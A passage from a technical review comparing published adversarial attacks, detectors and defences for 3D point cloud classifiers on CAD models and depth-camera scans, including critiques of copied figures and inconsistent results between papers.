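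On scans, CoSA, CFG, PF-Attack and MAT-Adv fool PointNet 44% to 64% of the time, whichever source model they use. The other five attacks succeed at most 20.5% of the time, except that KNN reaches 40.9% with DGCNN as the source. PointNet's resistance to point clouds built on other networks therefore depends on the attack, not just on PointNet's design.

### The larger budget

In the paper by Tang, Gao and colleagues, MAT-Adv lost its advantage on scans at ε = 0.45 and succeeded more often on CAD models. The newer comparison, by Tang, Liu and colleagues, shows no such reversal. Between the two budgets, MAT-Adv's average over the twelve pairs rises from 29.7% to 33.3% on CAD models and from 50.4% to 50.7% on scans. The earlier jump on CAD models coincided with penalties ten times weaker. If Tang, Liu and colleagues kept the stronger penalties at both budgets, that would explain why the jump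 did not recur. They also used ModelNet40 instead of ModelNet10 and partly different target models.

CoSA also gains little from the larger budget, going from 51.0% to 55.0% on CAD models and from 68.7% to 70.5% on scans. If the reported distances are squared, as in the formulas given earlier, its average of 0.00175 corresponds to roughly 0.04 between an altered point and the nearest original one, and its Hausdorff distance of 0.0107 to about 0.10 for the farthest point. A limit of 0.18 per coordinate would then rarely restrict the attack, which may explain why raising the limit to 0.45 changes little.

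### Copied figures and two ways of counting

Many of the ModelNet40 results come from earlier papers. All eight rates for KNN, AdvPC, PF-Attack and CFG between PointNet and DGCNN at ε = 0.18 are identical to those that Pang and colleagues published, and the KNN and AdvPC figures go back to Hamdi and colleagues. *Topo-ADV* also reprints the 6.0% and 7.2% for KNN. Results from 250 objects in ten classes therefore appear beside results that Tang, Liu and colleagues describe as covering the full test set of 2,468.

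The copying is also uneven. The AdvPC rates match the original at ε = 0.18 but not at ε = 0.45, where the transfer rate from DGCNN to PointNet is 21.3% instead of 32.8%. CFG's transfer rates from PointNet to DGCNN and PCT match, but its success rate against PointNet itself is 90.4%, not the original 100%. A new run would be unlikely to reproduce the transfer rates exactly but fall almost ten points short on the easier white-box result.

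3D-Adv's low success rate against PointMamba suggested that the figures on scans exclude those the network mislabelled before the attack, and the results for PointNet and DGCNN support this. The numbers of training and test clouds exactly match those Yan and colleagues give for PB_T50_RS. In the 2019 tests on that dataset, PointNet mislabelled 31.8% of unaltered scans and DGCNN 21.9%. Of the 54 success rates against these two networks at ε = 0.18, twenty are lower than the same network's error rate in those tests. Some attacks might correct a few existing errors, but if those errors were counted, 3D-Adv would have to correct most of PointNet's to reach its 3.5%.

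Some of the copied ModelNet40 figures, by contrast, include existing errors, so the true increase from CAD models to scans is probably a little larger than the averages show for KNN, AdvPC and PF-Attack.

### Conflicting results on scans

Several attacks have now been tested on scans by more than one laboratory, and the results often disagree. The next table gives success rates in per cent at ε = 0.18, without any defence. The earlier CFG figures come from Pang and colleagues, and the others from Tang, Gao and colleagues.

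| Attack | Source and target | Earlier paper | 2026 comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFG | PointNet to DGCNN | 58.3 | 51.5 |
| CFG | PointNet to PCT | 63.6 | 62.8 |
| AdvPC | PointNet to DGCNN | 26.33 | 36.4 |
| AOF | PointNet to DGCNN | 23.58 | 44.8 |
| PF-Attack | PointNet to DGCNN | 39.05 | 40.3 |
| MAT-Adv | PointNet to DGCNN | 44.92 | 44.9 |
| AdvPC | DGCNN to PointNet | 17.21 | 18.5 |
| AOF | DGCNN to PointNet | 22.55 | 17.5 |
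| PF-Attack | DGCNN to PointNet | 41.20 | 52.8 |
| MAT-Adv | DGCNN to PointNet | 22.72 | 50.3 |

AOF's success rate from PointNet to DGCNN differs by 21 points between the two papers. Chance in the choice of objects cannot explain this gap, because the standard error of a success rate near 50% is about one point for 2,882 independent clouds, and about two points if all the crops of one object behave alike. The two papers probably used different variants of the dataset, since the earlier rates fit a test set of 581 uncropped objects. But a harder variant should shift results in a consistent direction, and AOF does better in the newer comparison from PointNet to DGCNN and worse from DGCNN to PointNet. The particular networks each group trained, or the attack settings, must also have played a part.

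The MAT-Adv results are the strangest, because Keke Tang led both studies, yet some of the rates differ widely. For transfer from PointNet to DGCNN, the rates are almost identical at both budgets although the test sets appear to differ, which suggests that the newer paper copied them. For transfer from DGCNN to PointNet at ε = 0.45, the earlier paper reported 23.41% on scans and 75.22% on CAD models, which was its strongest evidence against the thin-margin explanation. The newer paper reports 52.4% on scans and 37.6% on CAD models, so the MAT-Adv results now support that explanation. AOF and AdvPC still transfer slightly worse from DGCNN to PointNet on scans than on CAD models.

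Tang, Liu and colleagues report the same CFG results as Pang and colleagues on CAD models but lower ones on scans. Their PF-Attack results from PointNet to DGCNN and PCT match those of Pang and colleagues on both datasets. The lower CFG results are not necessarily unfair, because Pang and colleagues did not specify which variant of ScanObjectNN they used, so Tang, Liu and colleagues may have had to rerun the attack. But the difference affects the size of CoSA's advantage. From PointNet to DGCNN on scans, CoSA's 66.2% is 14.7 points above the CFG result that Tang, Liu and colleagues report but only 7.9 points above the one that Pang and colleagues published.

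## Why an altered scan can look like a noisy one

An attacker gains little from fooling a classifier if other software, or a person checking the data, can spot and discard the altered scans. Stray points and dents are suspicious in a clean CAD model, but real scans are full of them. Kim, Hua and colleagues ran an early attack on ScanObjectNN in *Minimal Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning on 3D Point Clouds*. They judged from pictures of the results that the altered scans were "neither noticeable in perception nor distinguishable from common noise". Given how depth cameras work, this is plausible for small, smooth alterations, but nobody appears to have tested it, and the usual perturbation budgets allow displacements far larger than ordinary sensor noise.

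### Sources of noise in a scan

The first Kinect, a cheap and widely studied depth camera, projects a pattern of light and calculates depth from how far the pattern appears to shift in the image. This shift shrinks with distance, so an error of a fraction of a pixel matters more on a distant surface. *Real-Time Surface Fitting to RGBD Sensor Data* (2021) gives the standard deviation of the depth error as:

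σ_Z = 0.001425 · Z²

Both σ_Z and the distance Z are in metres. The error is 1.4 mm at a distance of 1 m, 5.7 mm at 2 m and 22.8 mm at 4 m. Sideways errors are at most about half as large.

The second Kinect measures the travel time of light, and *Enhancement of 3D Camera Synthetic Training Data with Noise Models* (2024) found that its jitter changes little with distance. The sensor also has a roughly constant offset of 18 mm, according to *Collaborative Large-Scale Dense 3D Reconstruction with Online Inter-Agent Pose Optimisation* (2018). If the camera sees an object from only one side, the offset shifts the whole object, and centring the point cloud removes the shift. If the camera records the object from opposite sides, the offset could make it up to 3.6 cm too thick or too thin, unless the reconstruction software corrects for it.

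Some errors form patterns across the image. *Evaluating and Improving the Depth Accuracy of Kinect for Windows v2* (2022) reports that when the camera pointed straight at a wall from 1 to 4 m away, the measured depths formed rings instead of a flat plane. On a circular target, depths along the contour differed from depths in the middle. *Influence of Depth Camera Noise Models on Respiration Estimation* (2024) attributes errors at object borders to failed triangulation and to light that reaches the wrong pixel. These errors leave ragged edges and stray points.

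Holes appear in a scan wherever something blocks the camera's view. A chair pushed under a desk may lose most of its seat. Point density also varies, because a nearby surface that faces the camera fills more pixels than a distant or slanted one. Cutting the object out of the room scan leaves in stray background points and removes parts of the object, as in ScanObjectNN.

### What averaging many frames leaves behind

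Reconstruction software combines many overlapping frames into one surface, which removes some kinds of noise much better than others. *Noise Analysis and Modeling of the PMD Flexx2 Depth Camera* (2024) models each pixel's error as an independent draw from a Gaussian distribution. If the errors are also independent from frame to frame, averaging k frames divides their standard deviation by √k, so averaging 100 frames reduces a standard deviation of 5.7 mm to about 0.6 mm.

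Averaging does not shrink an error that is the same in every frame. If the camera always measures the middle of a table top 3 mm too low, the average of 100 frames is also 3 mm too low. Recording from several positions helps somewhat, because the rings of a Kinect v2 then fall on different parts of the object. But the software also has to estimate the camera's position for each frame, and mistakes in that estimate can bend or double a surface. The resulting surfaces are smooth but slightly wrong, which fits the low-frequency noise that Uy and colleagues saw in their scans.

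Published jitter figures tend to leave out this smooth part of the error. *Enhancement of 3D Camera Synthetic Training Data with Noise Models* measures jitter by smoothing the depth values of all scans taken from the same distance and angle, then calculating how far the raw values deviate from the smoothed ones. The smoothing was meant to account for a paper target that was not perfectly flat, but it also excludes any gradual distortion by the camera from the jitter figure. The total error of a fused scan can therefore be larger than the jitter formula suggests.

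Smooth attacks should blend into a fused scan better than attacks that move each point independently. Examples of smooth attacks are AOF, which mainly alters an object's overall form, and MAT-Adv, which moves groups of points together. Independent jitter would be less noticeable in a single raw frame, because the sensor produces it too. These predictions follow from how the noise arises, and no published experiment appears to have tested them.

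### Budgets and displacements in centimetres

For an object that fits in a ball of radius 0.5 m, the two usual budgets of 0.18 and 0.45 correspond to 9 cm and 22.5 cm. If the limit applies to each coordinate separately, a point can move up to 15.6 cm or 39 cm. The Kinect formula gives a standard deviation of 9 cm only at a distance of about 8 m, so an attack that used the whole budget on every point would not look like jitter from a camera in the same room.

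Attacks usually move points much less than the budget allows. In *Less Is More*, Tang, Hao and colleagues (2025) tuned several white-box attacks for the highest possible success, then measured the distortion. All the attacks reached 100% success on both ModelNet40 and ScanObjectNN. One measure of distortion was the L2 distance, the square root of the sum of all squared displacements. Dividing it by the square root of the number of points moved gives a typical displacement per point.

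The table compares these displacements with sensor noise, assuming that each object fills a ball of radius 1 before conversion. The attack figures are for DGCNN classifying scans. PGD takes repeated gradient steps and keeps the total change within a set limit, SI-Adv restricts the directions in which points move, and SCP is the sparse attack that *Less Is More* introduced.

| Error or displacement | Normalised units | Object with a radius of 0.5 m |
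|---|---|---|
| Kinect jitter at 1 m, single frame | 0.003 | 1.4 mm |
| Kinect jitter at 2 m, single frame | 0.011 | 5.7 mm |
| Kinect jitter at 4 m, single frame | 0.046 | 2.3 cm |
| SI-Adv | 0.024 | 1.2 cm |
| AOF | 0.034 | 1.7 cm |
| PGD | 0.086 | 4.3 cm |
| SCP, moved points only | 0.089 | 4.5 cm |
| Budget of 0.18 | 0.18 | 9 cm |
| Budget of 0.45 | 0.45 | 22.5 cm |

SI-Adv and AOF move points two to three times as far as the Kinect's jitter at 2 m, but not as far as its jitter at 4 m. After fusion has removed most of the jitter, displacements of 1 to 2 cm would stand out if neighbouring points moved in unrelated directions. CoSA, which targets networks the attacker cannot access, moves points about 2 cm on average and 5 cm at most, if its reported distances are squared distances.

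An alteration is harder to tell from sensor noise on a small object, because the attack's budget shrinks with the object while the noise does not. On a bag with a radius of 20 cm, a budget of 0.18 allows a shift of only 3.6 cm. The same jitter of 5.7 mm is 0.029 in the bag's normalised units, about the size of AOF's displacements.

Attacks also tend to need less distortion on scans. Tang, Hao and colleagues tested PGD, SI-Adv, AOF, GeoA3 and another gradient method, IFGM, against four classifiers. In all 20 combinations, the Chamfer distance was smaller on scans than on CAD models. Part of the difference may come from the scans' missing surfaces, because 1,024 points on half an object lie closer together, so an altered point is closer to its nearest original point. But the L2 distance, which does not depend on spacing, is also smaller on scans for AOF and SI-Adv against all four classifiers.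 Kim and colleagues found smaller Chamfer distances on scans for all five of their classifiers, although they scaled the two datasets differently. These results fit the thin-margin explanation, at least for white-box attacks. They also mean that alterations are smaller on the dataset where natural noise is larger.

### How much a detector needs to know

A simple calculation shows what makes detection difficult. A point cloud has 1,024 points, and sensor noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 in each of its 3,072 coordinates. On an object with a radius of 0.5 m this is 5 mm, close to the Kinect's jitter at 2 m. An attacker then shifts every point by a distance of 0.01. Suppose first that the detector knows both the noise level σ and where each point would lie without noise. It can subtract the true coordinates from the measured ones and add up the squared residuals r:

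S = Σ r² / σ²

Without an attack, each term averages 1, so S averages 3,072, with a standard deviation of √(2 · 3,072), or about 78. The attack adds (0.01/0.01)² = 1 for each point, whatever the direction of the shift, which raises the average to 4,096. That increase is about 13 standard deviations, so this detector would almost never miss the attack, even though each shift is no larger than the noise.

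Stronger noise also raises S, so a detector that does not know the noise level exactly can mistake noise for an attack. An unaltered cloud averages 4,096 if the true standard deviation is √(4,096/3,072) = 1.155 times the assumed one. By the Kinect formula, moving the camera from 2 m to 2.15 m from the object increases the noise by that much. A detector that allows for such differences can no longer treat a sum of 4,096 as evidence of an attack.

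The true surface is usually unknown too, so the detector has to estimate it from the same points that the attacker may have moved. This method can catch isolated shifts, because a point 1 cm above its neighbours does not fit a plane through them. But suppose the attacker raises a smooth bulge, 1 cm high and 50 cm wide, on a table with 2 m² of surface. If 1,024 points cover the table, a patch 15 cm across contains about nine of them. Even at the top of the bulge, the surface within that patch departs from flat by only about 2 mm, which is less than the 5 mm of noise. The fitted plane rises with the bulge, so the residuals hardly change.

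Small shifts are therefore easy to detect when the surface and the noise level are known, but can be impossible to detect with this sum otherwise. ModelNet40 comes close to meeting these conditions because its surfaces are noise-free, although a detector given only the altered cloud still has to estimate the original shape. On scans, it has to estimate both the shape and the noise level. A detector could also use the direction of the shifts, which the sum ignores, and their effect on a classifier's scores, since random shifts of the same size usually change those scores far less than adversarial ones do.

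### SCP, which moves a few points a long way

SCP avoids changing most of the cloud. It first picks the 256 points whose movement would affect the classifier's loss most, then selects a smaller group whose movements reinforce each other. To decide whether a new point fits the group, it uses the second derivatives of the loss. If A holds the second derivatives for the current group, C those for the new point and B the interactions between the two, SCP accepts the point when this matrix is positive definite:

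C − BᵀA⁻¹B

With one coordinate per point, this is an ordinary number. If A and C are both 2 and the interaction B is 1, the result is 2 − 1/2 = 1.5, and the point joins the group. If B is 3, the result is 2 − 9/2 = −2.5, and SCP rejects the point. In practice, the attack also accepts values very slightly below zero. The condition means that the loss curves upwards in every direction. Moving both points half the distance then lowers the loss by more than the average reduction from moving either point alone the full distance. *Less Is More* prints this inequality the wrong way round for an upward-curving loss, but the upward curve does help an attack that minimises the loss.

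The next table gives SCP's reported distortion at 100% success. The last column is calculated from the L2 distance and the number of moved points, for an object with a radius of 0.5 m. PTv1 is the first version of Point Transformer, and Mamba3D is a state-space model.

| Classifier | Dataset | Points moved | Chamfer (×10⁻⁴) | Hausdorff (×10⁻²) | L2 | Typical shift of a moved point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
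| PointNet | CAD models | 34 | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 4.5 cm |
| PointNet | scans | 32 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 5.9 cm |
| DGCNN | CAD models | 62 | 1.06 | 0.84 | 1.38 | 8.8 cm |
| DGCNN | scans | 60 | 1.68 | 0.46 | 0.69 | 4.5 cm |
| PTv1 | CAD models | 52 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 5.5 cm |
| PTv1 | scans | 53 | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.37 | 2.5 cm |
| Mamba3D | CAD models | 49 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.01 | 7.2 cm |
| Mamba3D | scans | 51 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 6.2 cm |

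SCP needs to alter about as many points on scans as on CAD models. Its Chamfer distance is very low mainly because about 95% of the points do not move and add nothing to the average. The rest typically move several centimetres, several times the Kinect's jitter at 2 m. SCP alters 49 points and dense attacks alter 1,024, so the difference is a factor of about 21, although Tang, Hao and colleagues describe it as two orders of magnitude.

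An attack that moves even fewer points has to move each one farther. Limited to two points, SCP still fooled PointNet on 87.8% of CAD models and 89.3% of scans. Each point moved about 16 cm on CAD models and 7.5 cm on scans, again for an object with a radius of 0.5 m. PointNet is especially vulnerable to this attack because a single point can supply many of its maxima. Two stray points in an otherwise normal scan could pass for errors at an object's border, but software that removes outliers might delete them.

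The same experiments offer weak evidence that smooth attacks suit scans better. Tang, Hao and colleagues measured how much each attack changes the surface's local curvature. Against all four classifiers, PGD changed curvature about a third more on scans than on CAD models. AOF changed it less on scans than on CAD models against three of the four, and its change on scans was only about half as large as PGD's. But AOF also moves points less far, so its smoothness may not be the only reason for the difference. The researchers did not compare these changes with the curvature errors of ordinary scans.

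The comparison of SCP with older sparse attacks is less reliable. The figures it uses for the attack by Kim and colleagues on PointNet, including the 91.72% success rate on scans, are identical to those Kim and colleagues originally reported, which they measured on the OBJ_BG variant. Tang, Hao and colleagues do not specify which variant they used for SCP, so the two attacks may have been tested on different scans.

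### Topo-ADV and missing surfaces

Attackers can also hide their changes among the many holes in a scan. *Topo-ADV* (Nampoothiry, Venkatapuram and colleagues, April 2026) presents an attack that tries to change an object's holes and cavities. The attack finds them with persistent homology, a method that in effect grows a ball around every point. As the balls grow, they merge into connected pieces, form loops and enclose voids, and eventually fill them. The lifetime of a loop or void is the range of ball sizes over which it exists. Those with long lifetimes are usually real features, such as the gap between a chair's legs, and those with short lifetimes are usually accidents of sampling.

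The attack minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

L = 10 · L_cls + 0.001 · L_PH + 5 · L_geom

L_cls falls as the classifier moves towards a wrong label. L_PH, the topological term, first shortens the longest lifetimes and later lengthens them. L_geom penalises distortion of the surface. After each step, the attack keeps only the part of each displacement that runs along the original surface, which is the opposite of CFG's rule. Points can then spread apart and leave a gap, or crowd together, without rising off the surface.

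On PB_T50_RS, the hardest variant of ScanObjectNN, Topo-ADV fooled both PointNet and DGCNN every time. The Chamfer distance was 0.0037 for PointNet and 0.0396 for DGCNN, against 0.0024 in the reported ModelNet40 comparison. The paper's formula adds the average distances in both directions between the original and altered scans, so on an object with a radius of 0.5 m, the average distance is about 1 mm for PointNet and 1 cm for DGCNN. The Kinect's jitter at 2 m is well above the PointNet figure but below the DGCNN one. The budget of 0.55 would have allowed 27.5 cm.

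Nampoothiry and colleagues also compare Topo-ADV's Chamfer distance of 0.0024 on ModelNet40 with 0.32 for CFG, but the two figures are probably in different units. If the units were the same, Topo-ADV would be more than 100 times less conspicuous by this measure. However, Pang and colleagues gave the 0.32 without units, and CFG has the smaller L2 distance in the same comparison, 0.22 against 0.54 for Topo-ADV.

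It is also unclear how much the topological loss contributes. On ModelNet40 with PointNet, the attack succeeded on 99.19% of objects with L_cls alone, on 99.09% with L_cls and L_PH, and on 99.86% with everything included. Changing an object's topology may therefore be mostly a side effect of fooling the classifier. To measure the change, the researchers used persistence entropy, which is high when many features have similar lifetimes and low when a few dominate. If p_i is one feature's share of the total lifetime, the entropy is:

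E = −Σ p_i · log p_i

Two voids with equal lifetimes have an entropy of 0.69, while two whose lifetimes are split 90:10 have an entropy of 0.33. On the synthetic datasets, the attack shifted the entropy for voids by about 1.49 on average, compared with 0.06 for connected pieces and 0.03 for loops. The paper doesn't report these shifts for scans or compare the attack with random displacements, which would also create and destroy small voids.

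A missing patch is unusual on a CAD model, but in a scan it may just mean that a desk stood in front of a chair. The cropping in PB_T50_RS can remove up to half of an object's points, while an attack that deletes 50 of 1,024 points removes less than 5%. A detector that rejected every object with a missing part would reject many unaltered scans. Extra holes are therefore less suspicious in principle, but nobody has measured whether the gaps that Topo-ADV creates match those caused by occlusion in size and position.

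### Detectors tested on CAD models

The available detectors show how hard the task is even without scan noise. *3D-VFD* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) compares each point cloud with a smoothed copy of itself, calculating 13 differences per point in surface direction, curvature and related properties. It reduces these to 78 summary numbers, which a simple classifier uses to decide whether the cloud is adversarial. Zhu and colleagues trained a separate detector for each attack, using 1,460 pairs of clean and altered ModelNet40 clouds and keeping a tenth of them for testing.

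The best version was right about 80.3% of the time when the attack had shifted points, 77.0% when it had added 32 points and 52.7% when it had removed 50. For the last two attacks, the researchers resampled the clean clouds to the same number of points so that the detector could not just count them. Guessing would give 50%, so deleted points were almost undetectable even on complete CAD models. On scans, sensor noise would also create differences between a cloud and its smoothed copy, but the experiments included none.

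Another detector uses the direction of the shifts, unlike the sum of squares. In *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Point Sets*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2019) disturb a point cloud many times by adding noise, rounding its coordinates or dropping points, and measure how much the classifier's scores vary. An adversarial cloud usually lies in a narrow region where the classifier picks the wrong label, so small disturbances change its scores more than they change a clean object's.

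The next table shows their results for PointNet on ModelNet40, with the best settings for each attack. AUC is the probability that the detector rates a random altered cloud as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing would score 0.5. The last two columns use clean objects that PointNet labelled correctly.

| Attack | AUC, clean objects labelled correctly | AUC, all clean objects | Attacks caught at 5% false alarms | Attacks caught at 10% false alarms |
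|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts all points | 0.938 | 0.917 | 61.3% | 80.8% |
| Removes 20 points | 0.952 | 0.923 | 65.7% | 88.7% |
| Removes 40 points | 0.934 | 0.901 | 54.3% | 77.6% |
| Adds 32 points | 0.982 | 0.973 | 93.2% | 95.2% |

This detector works fairly well, including when points are deleted. But if only 10 of 1,000 objects were altered by shifting their points, a threshold with a 5% false alarm rate would catch about 6 of them and wrongly flag about 50 others. Zhang and colleagues also adapted an attack to evade their own detector. In most cases the detector did about as well or better against it, but the adapted attack was also much weaker, leaving PointNet 64% to 88% accurate.

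The detector would probably do worse on scans. Its AUC falls when the test includes clean objects that PointNet mislabels, because their scores are unstable too. PointNet's accuracy was 89.2%, so the two AUC figures for shifted points imply an AUC of about 0.74 against the mislabelled objects. PointNet mislabels 31.8% of scans in PB_T50_RS. If nothing else changed, that higher error rate would lower the overall AUC from 0.917 to about 0.875. Thin margins among the correctly labelled scans would lower it further.

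Zhang and colleagues designed the detector to catch "potential attack data or noisy sensing data", so it does not distinguish between the two. A robot could reject both, but it might then reject many ordinary scans. No published detector appears to have been tested on whether it can tell attacked scans from unaltered noisy ones.

### What people notice

Claims about how people perceive altered point clouds mostly rest on example pictures. *Geometry-Aware Generation of Adversarial Point Clouds*, the 2019 paper that introduced GeoA3, argues that people judge the shape of a point cloud from depth and outline, because it has no texture or shading. It presents examples of the earlier attack by Xiang and colleagues as easy to notice, while *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on 3D Point Cloud Classification* describes altered point clouds as hard to identify. The two papers may be describing different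 attacks, and neither claim comes from a test of human observers.

In a backdoor attack, an attacker plants altered examples in the training data so that the classifier learns a hidden trigger. *Imperceptible and Robust Backdoor Attack in 3D Point Cloud* (2022) includes a human study in which 20 participants saw a random mix of clean and altered point clouds and rated from 1 to 5 how likely it was that someone had modified each one. These ratings measure whether people can tell altered clouds from clean ones. Testing whether people mistake alterations for sensor noise would also require showing them noisy but unaltered scans.

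In the study closest in design, *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021), 105 participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk looked at rendered images of an ordinary traffic cone, an adversarial cone and two cones with ordinary damage. They judged the adversarial cone no more suspicious than the undamaged one and less suspicious than at least one of the damaged ones. The images showed solid surfaces, however, and a person looking at 1,024 bare points has much less information to judge by, whether the points come from an attack or from a bad scan.

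## Defences tested on CAD models and on scans

Software can stop an attack without recognising it, either by cleaning up every point cloud before classification or by including altered clouds in the classifier's training. In two papers that tested such defences on both CAD models and scans, attacks still worked more often on scans. Other experiments found little difference. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *APC*, also measured how much each defence worsens the classification of unaltered objects. They found that the attacks that got past one common defence did slightly less damage on scans than on CAD models.

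### How the common defences work

Random removal deletes a random subset of points before the model classifies the object. It typically deletes 500 of 1,024 points, so each point the attacker placed has a 49% chance of being deleted. Most objects remain recognisable from the other 524.

Outlier removal deletes only points that lie unusually far from their neighbours. It first calculates each point's average distance to its k nearest neighbours. It then takes the mean and the standard deviation of these averages over the whole cloud, and deletes every point above this threshold:

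threshold = mean + α · standard deviation

Ji, Wang and colleagues used k = 2 and α = 1.1 in *Benchmarking and Analyzing Robust Point Cloud Recognition*. DUP-Net starts with the same filter, then passes the remaining points through a network that adds new ones, which makes the surface denser and can fill gaps.

Adversarial training changes the classifier instead of the input. The defender attacks the training objects, then trains the classifier on both the altered and the clean point clouds, all with their correct labels. This works best against alterations similar to those used in training, and the defender has to repeat it for every new classifier.

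Outlier removal depends on how evenly a cloud's points are spaced. Suppose a filter deletes points whose neighbour distance is more than 1.1 standard deviations above the mean. In an invented example, the neighbour distances on a CAD model have a mean of 0.030 and a standard deviation of 0.004, so the threshold is 0.030 + 1.1 · 0.004 = 0.0344. A scan with uneven spacing might have a mean of 0.035 and a standard deviation of 0.015, which gives a threshold of 0.0515. The filter would delete a stray point with a neighbour distance of 0.045 from the CAD model but keep it in the scan.

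Large outliers can also keep the filter from removing smaller ones. If 50 of the CAD model's 1,024 points had a neighbour distance of 0.15, they would raise the threshold to about 0.065, and the point at 0.045 would stay. The filter also deletes ordinary points. If neighbour distances followed a normal distribution, about 14% of them would exceed the threshold, with or without an attack.

An attacker who knows the rule can design around it. Shi, Chen and colleagues, in *RDPA*, trained a network to move 36 points per object, with a loss that includes this term:

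L_msp = (1/N) · Σ d, over all neighbour distances d above mean + standard deviation

The loss term uses distances for two, four and eight neighbours, so it penalises stray points at several scales. On CAD models with PointNet, the term raised the attack's success rate after outlier removal from 57.4% to 81.4%. Without a defence, it lowered the rate from 95.4% to 93.5%.

### Two papers with higher success on scans

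Pang and colleagues tested four attacks against four defences, using PointNet as the source model and ε = 0.18. One defence, CCN, is a classifier whose architecture is meant to smooth out alterations. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Attack | Random removal, CAD | Random removal, scans | Outlier removal, CAD | Outlier removal, scans | CCN, CAD | CCN, scans | Adversarial training, CAD | Adversarial training, scans |
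|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D-Adv | 26.4 | 67.4 | 17.2 | 67.8 | 0 | 8.3 | 5.0 | 23.5 |
| GeoA3 | 58.3 | 77.6 | 43.8 | 59.4 | 11.25 | 23.4 | 3.8 | 27.5 |
| PF-Attack | 55.7 | 60.1 | 42.4 | 50.4 | 30.0 | 52.3 | 10.4 | 41.6 |
| CFG | 79.2 | 96.6 | 62.9 | 82.2 | 50.6 | 63.4 | 22.6 | 56.0 |

In all 16 comparisons, attacks succeed more often on scans than on CAD models. Uneven point spacing could explain part of the difference after outlier removal, which uses a distance threshold, but random removal and adversarial training use no such threshold. CFG's largest gap, 33 points, comes after adversarial training. Thin classification margins could explain that gap, since even a weakened attack could then change a label, but Pang and colleagues did not measure margins.

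Tang, Liu and colleagues found the same pattern with seven attacks, including their own CoSA. Without a defence, each attack fooled PointNet at least about 90% of the time on both datasets, so differences between the datasets appear only once a defence is in place. The next table shows their results averaged over the seven attacks, with PointNet as both source and target model and ε = 0.18.

| Defence | CAD models | Scans |
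|---|---|---|
| Random removal | 58.6 | 73.4 |
| Outlier removal | 35.1 | 61.8 |
| DUP-Net | 29.8 | 57.3 |
| Adversarial training | 16.9 | 37.8 |

KNN gains most after outlier removal, rising from 18.6% on CAD models to 73.0% on scans. This fits the spacing explanation, because KNN penalises large gaps around a point, so its alterations may need only a slightly higher threshold to survive. The thresholds the filter sets on the two datasets would be easy to check, but nobody appears to have published them.

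The pattern is weaker when the attacker has no access to the target model. After outlier removal, point clouds that CFG built on PointNet fooled PointMamba 51.8% of the time on CAD models and 39.3% on scans. CFG also succeeded less often against PointMamba on scans than on CAD models after random removal or DUP-Net.

### The disagreement over 3D-Adv

Pang and colleagues report that 3D-Adv succeeds 67.8% of the time on scans after outlier removal, while Tang, Liu and colleagues report only 24.5%. Their figures for CAD models are close, at 17.2% and 17.5%. For other attacks on scans, the later paper reports a lower success rate for CFG (67.2%, against 82.2% in the earlier paper) but a slightly higher one for PF-Attack (54.3%, against 50.4%).

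When Pang and colleagues raised the budget for 3D-Adv to 0.45, its success rate dropped from 67.8% to 48.7% after outlier removal on scans, and from 26.4% to 1.0% after random removal on CAD models. A larger budget gives the attacker more freedom, so neither drop is easy to explain. Tang, Liu and colleagues report almost the same drop on CAD models, from 26.6% to 1.6%, so the close agreement on CAD models may not come from two independent experiments.

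Results from a third group support the lower figure for scans. Jung and colleagues ran the point-shifting version of this attack and then applied outlier removal. PointNet labelled 78.6% of the altered scans correctly, against 79.7% of unaltered scans after the same filtering, so the attack had lost nearly all its effect. Even if every wrong label counted as a success, the attack's success rate would be 21.4%, close to the 24.5% that Tang, Liu and colleagues report. The match may be partly coincidental, because Jung and colleagues used OBJ_ONLY, an easier variant of ScanObjectNN.

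### Experiments with a small or reversed gap

Shi and colleagues compared seven attacks that move or delete only part of a point cloud, using PointNet as the classifier. All seven did slightly better on scans than on CAD models, and the defences hardly changed the gap, which averaged 3.0 points without a defence, 3.0 after random removal and 3.6 after outlier removal. After outlier removal, their own attack, RDPA, reached 81.4% on CAD models and 85.4% on scans, while the sparse attack by Kim and colleagues fell from about 90% on both datasets to 13.8% and 16.3%.

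Random removal even helped one of the attacks that delete points. Deleting 200 of the points that supply PointNet's maxima fooled it on 38.5% of CAD models and 40.4% of scans. After the defence randomly removed another 500 points, the rates rose to 50.9% and 53.2%.

*Rethinking Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks on Point Cloud Classification* (2025) tested ten attacks on DGCNN. With outlier removal as the defence, the attacks succeeded on average 95.5% of the time on CAD models and 96.0% on scans. With DUP-Net, the averages were 87.0% and 77.3%, and all ten attacks succeeded less often on scans than on CAD models.

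These rates are surprisingly high. On CAD models, the rate for 3D-Adv after outlier removal is 89.2%, whereas in experiments by Jung and colleagues, DGCNN correctly labelled 87.8% of clouds from the same type of attack after filtering. The attacks may have used the gradients of the defended classifier, which would make them much harder to stop than clouds made in advance and then filtered. The supplement that reports these rates doesn't describe this part of the procedure.

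### Errors that the attack did not cause

A defence can turn a correct label into a wrong one by damaging an unaltered object. A paper that reports only attack success rates may count that error as a successful attack. Such errors may have inflated the transfer results of Tang, Liu and colleagues. Without a defence, 3D-Adv clouds built on PointNet fool DGCNN on 1.4% of CAD models and 9.0% of scans. With outlier removal, the rates rise to 11.5% and 24.6%.

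The filter may have damaged the objects, or the researchers may have counted existing errors only in the tests with defences. In either case, similar errors would also inflate the results for the other attacks. A rough correction treats 3D-Adv's rate b as the error rate without an effective attack. If another attack has a reported rate r, the share of the remaining objects that it fools is:

s = (r − b) / (1 − b)

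For CFG on CAD models, this gives (0.411 − 0.115) / (1 − 0.115), or about 33%. The next table applies the correction to point clouds built on PointNet and tested on DGCNN after outlier removal. All figures are percentages.

| Attack | Reported, CAD | Reported, scans | Corrected, CAD | Corrected, scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KNN | 17.9 | 48.2 | 7 | 31 |
| AdvPC | 16.4 | 40.7 | 6 | 21 |
| AOF | 36.1 | 50.5 | 28 | 34 |
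| PF-Attack | 25.5 | 40.2 | 16 | 21 |
| CFG | 41.1 | 48.5 | 33 | 32 |
| CoSA | 55.2 | 57.9 | 49 | 44 |

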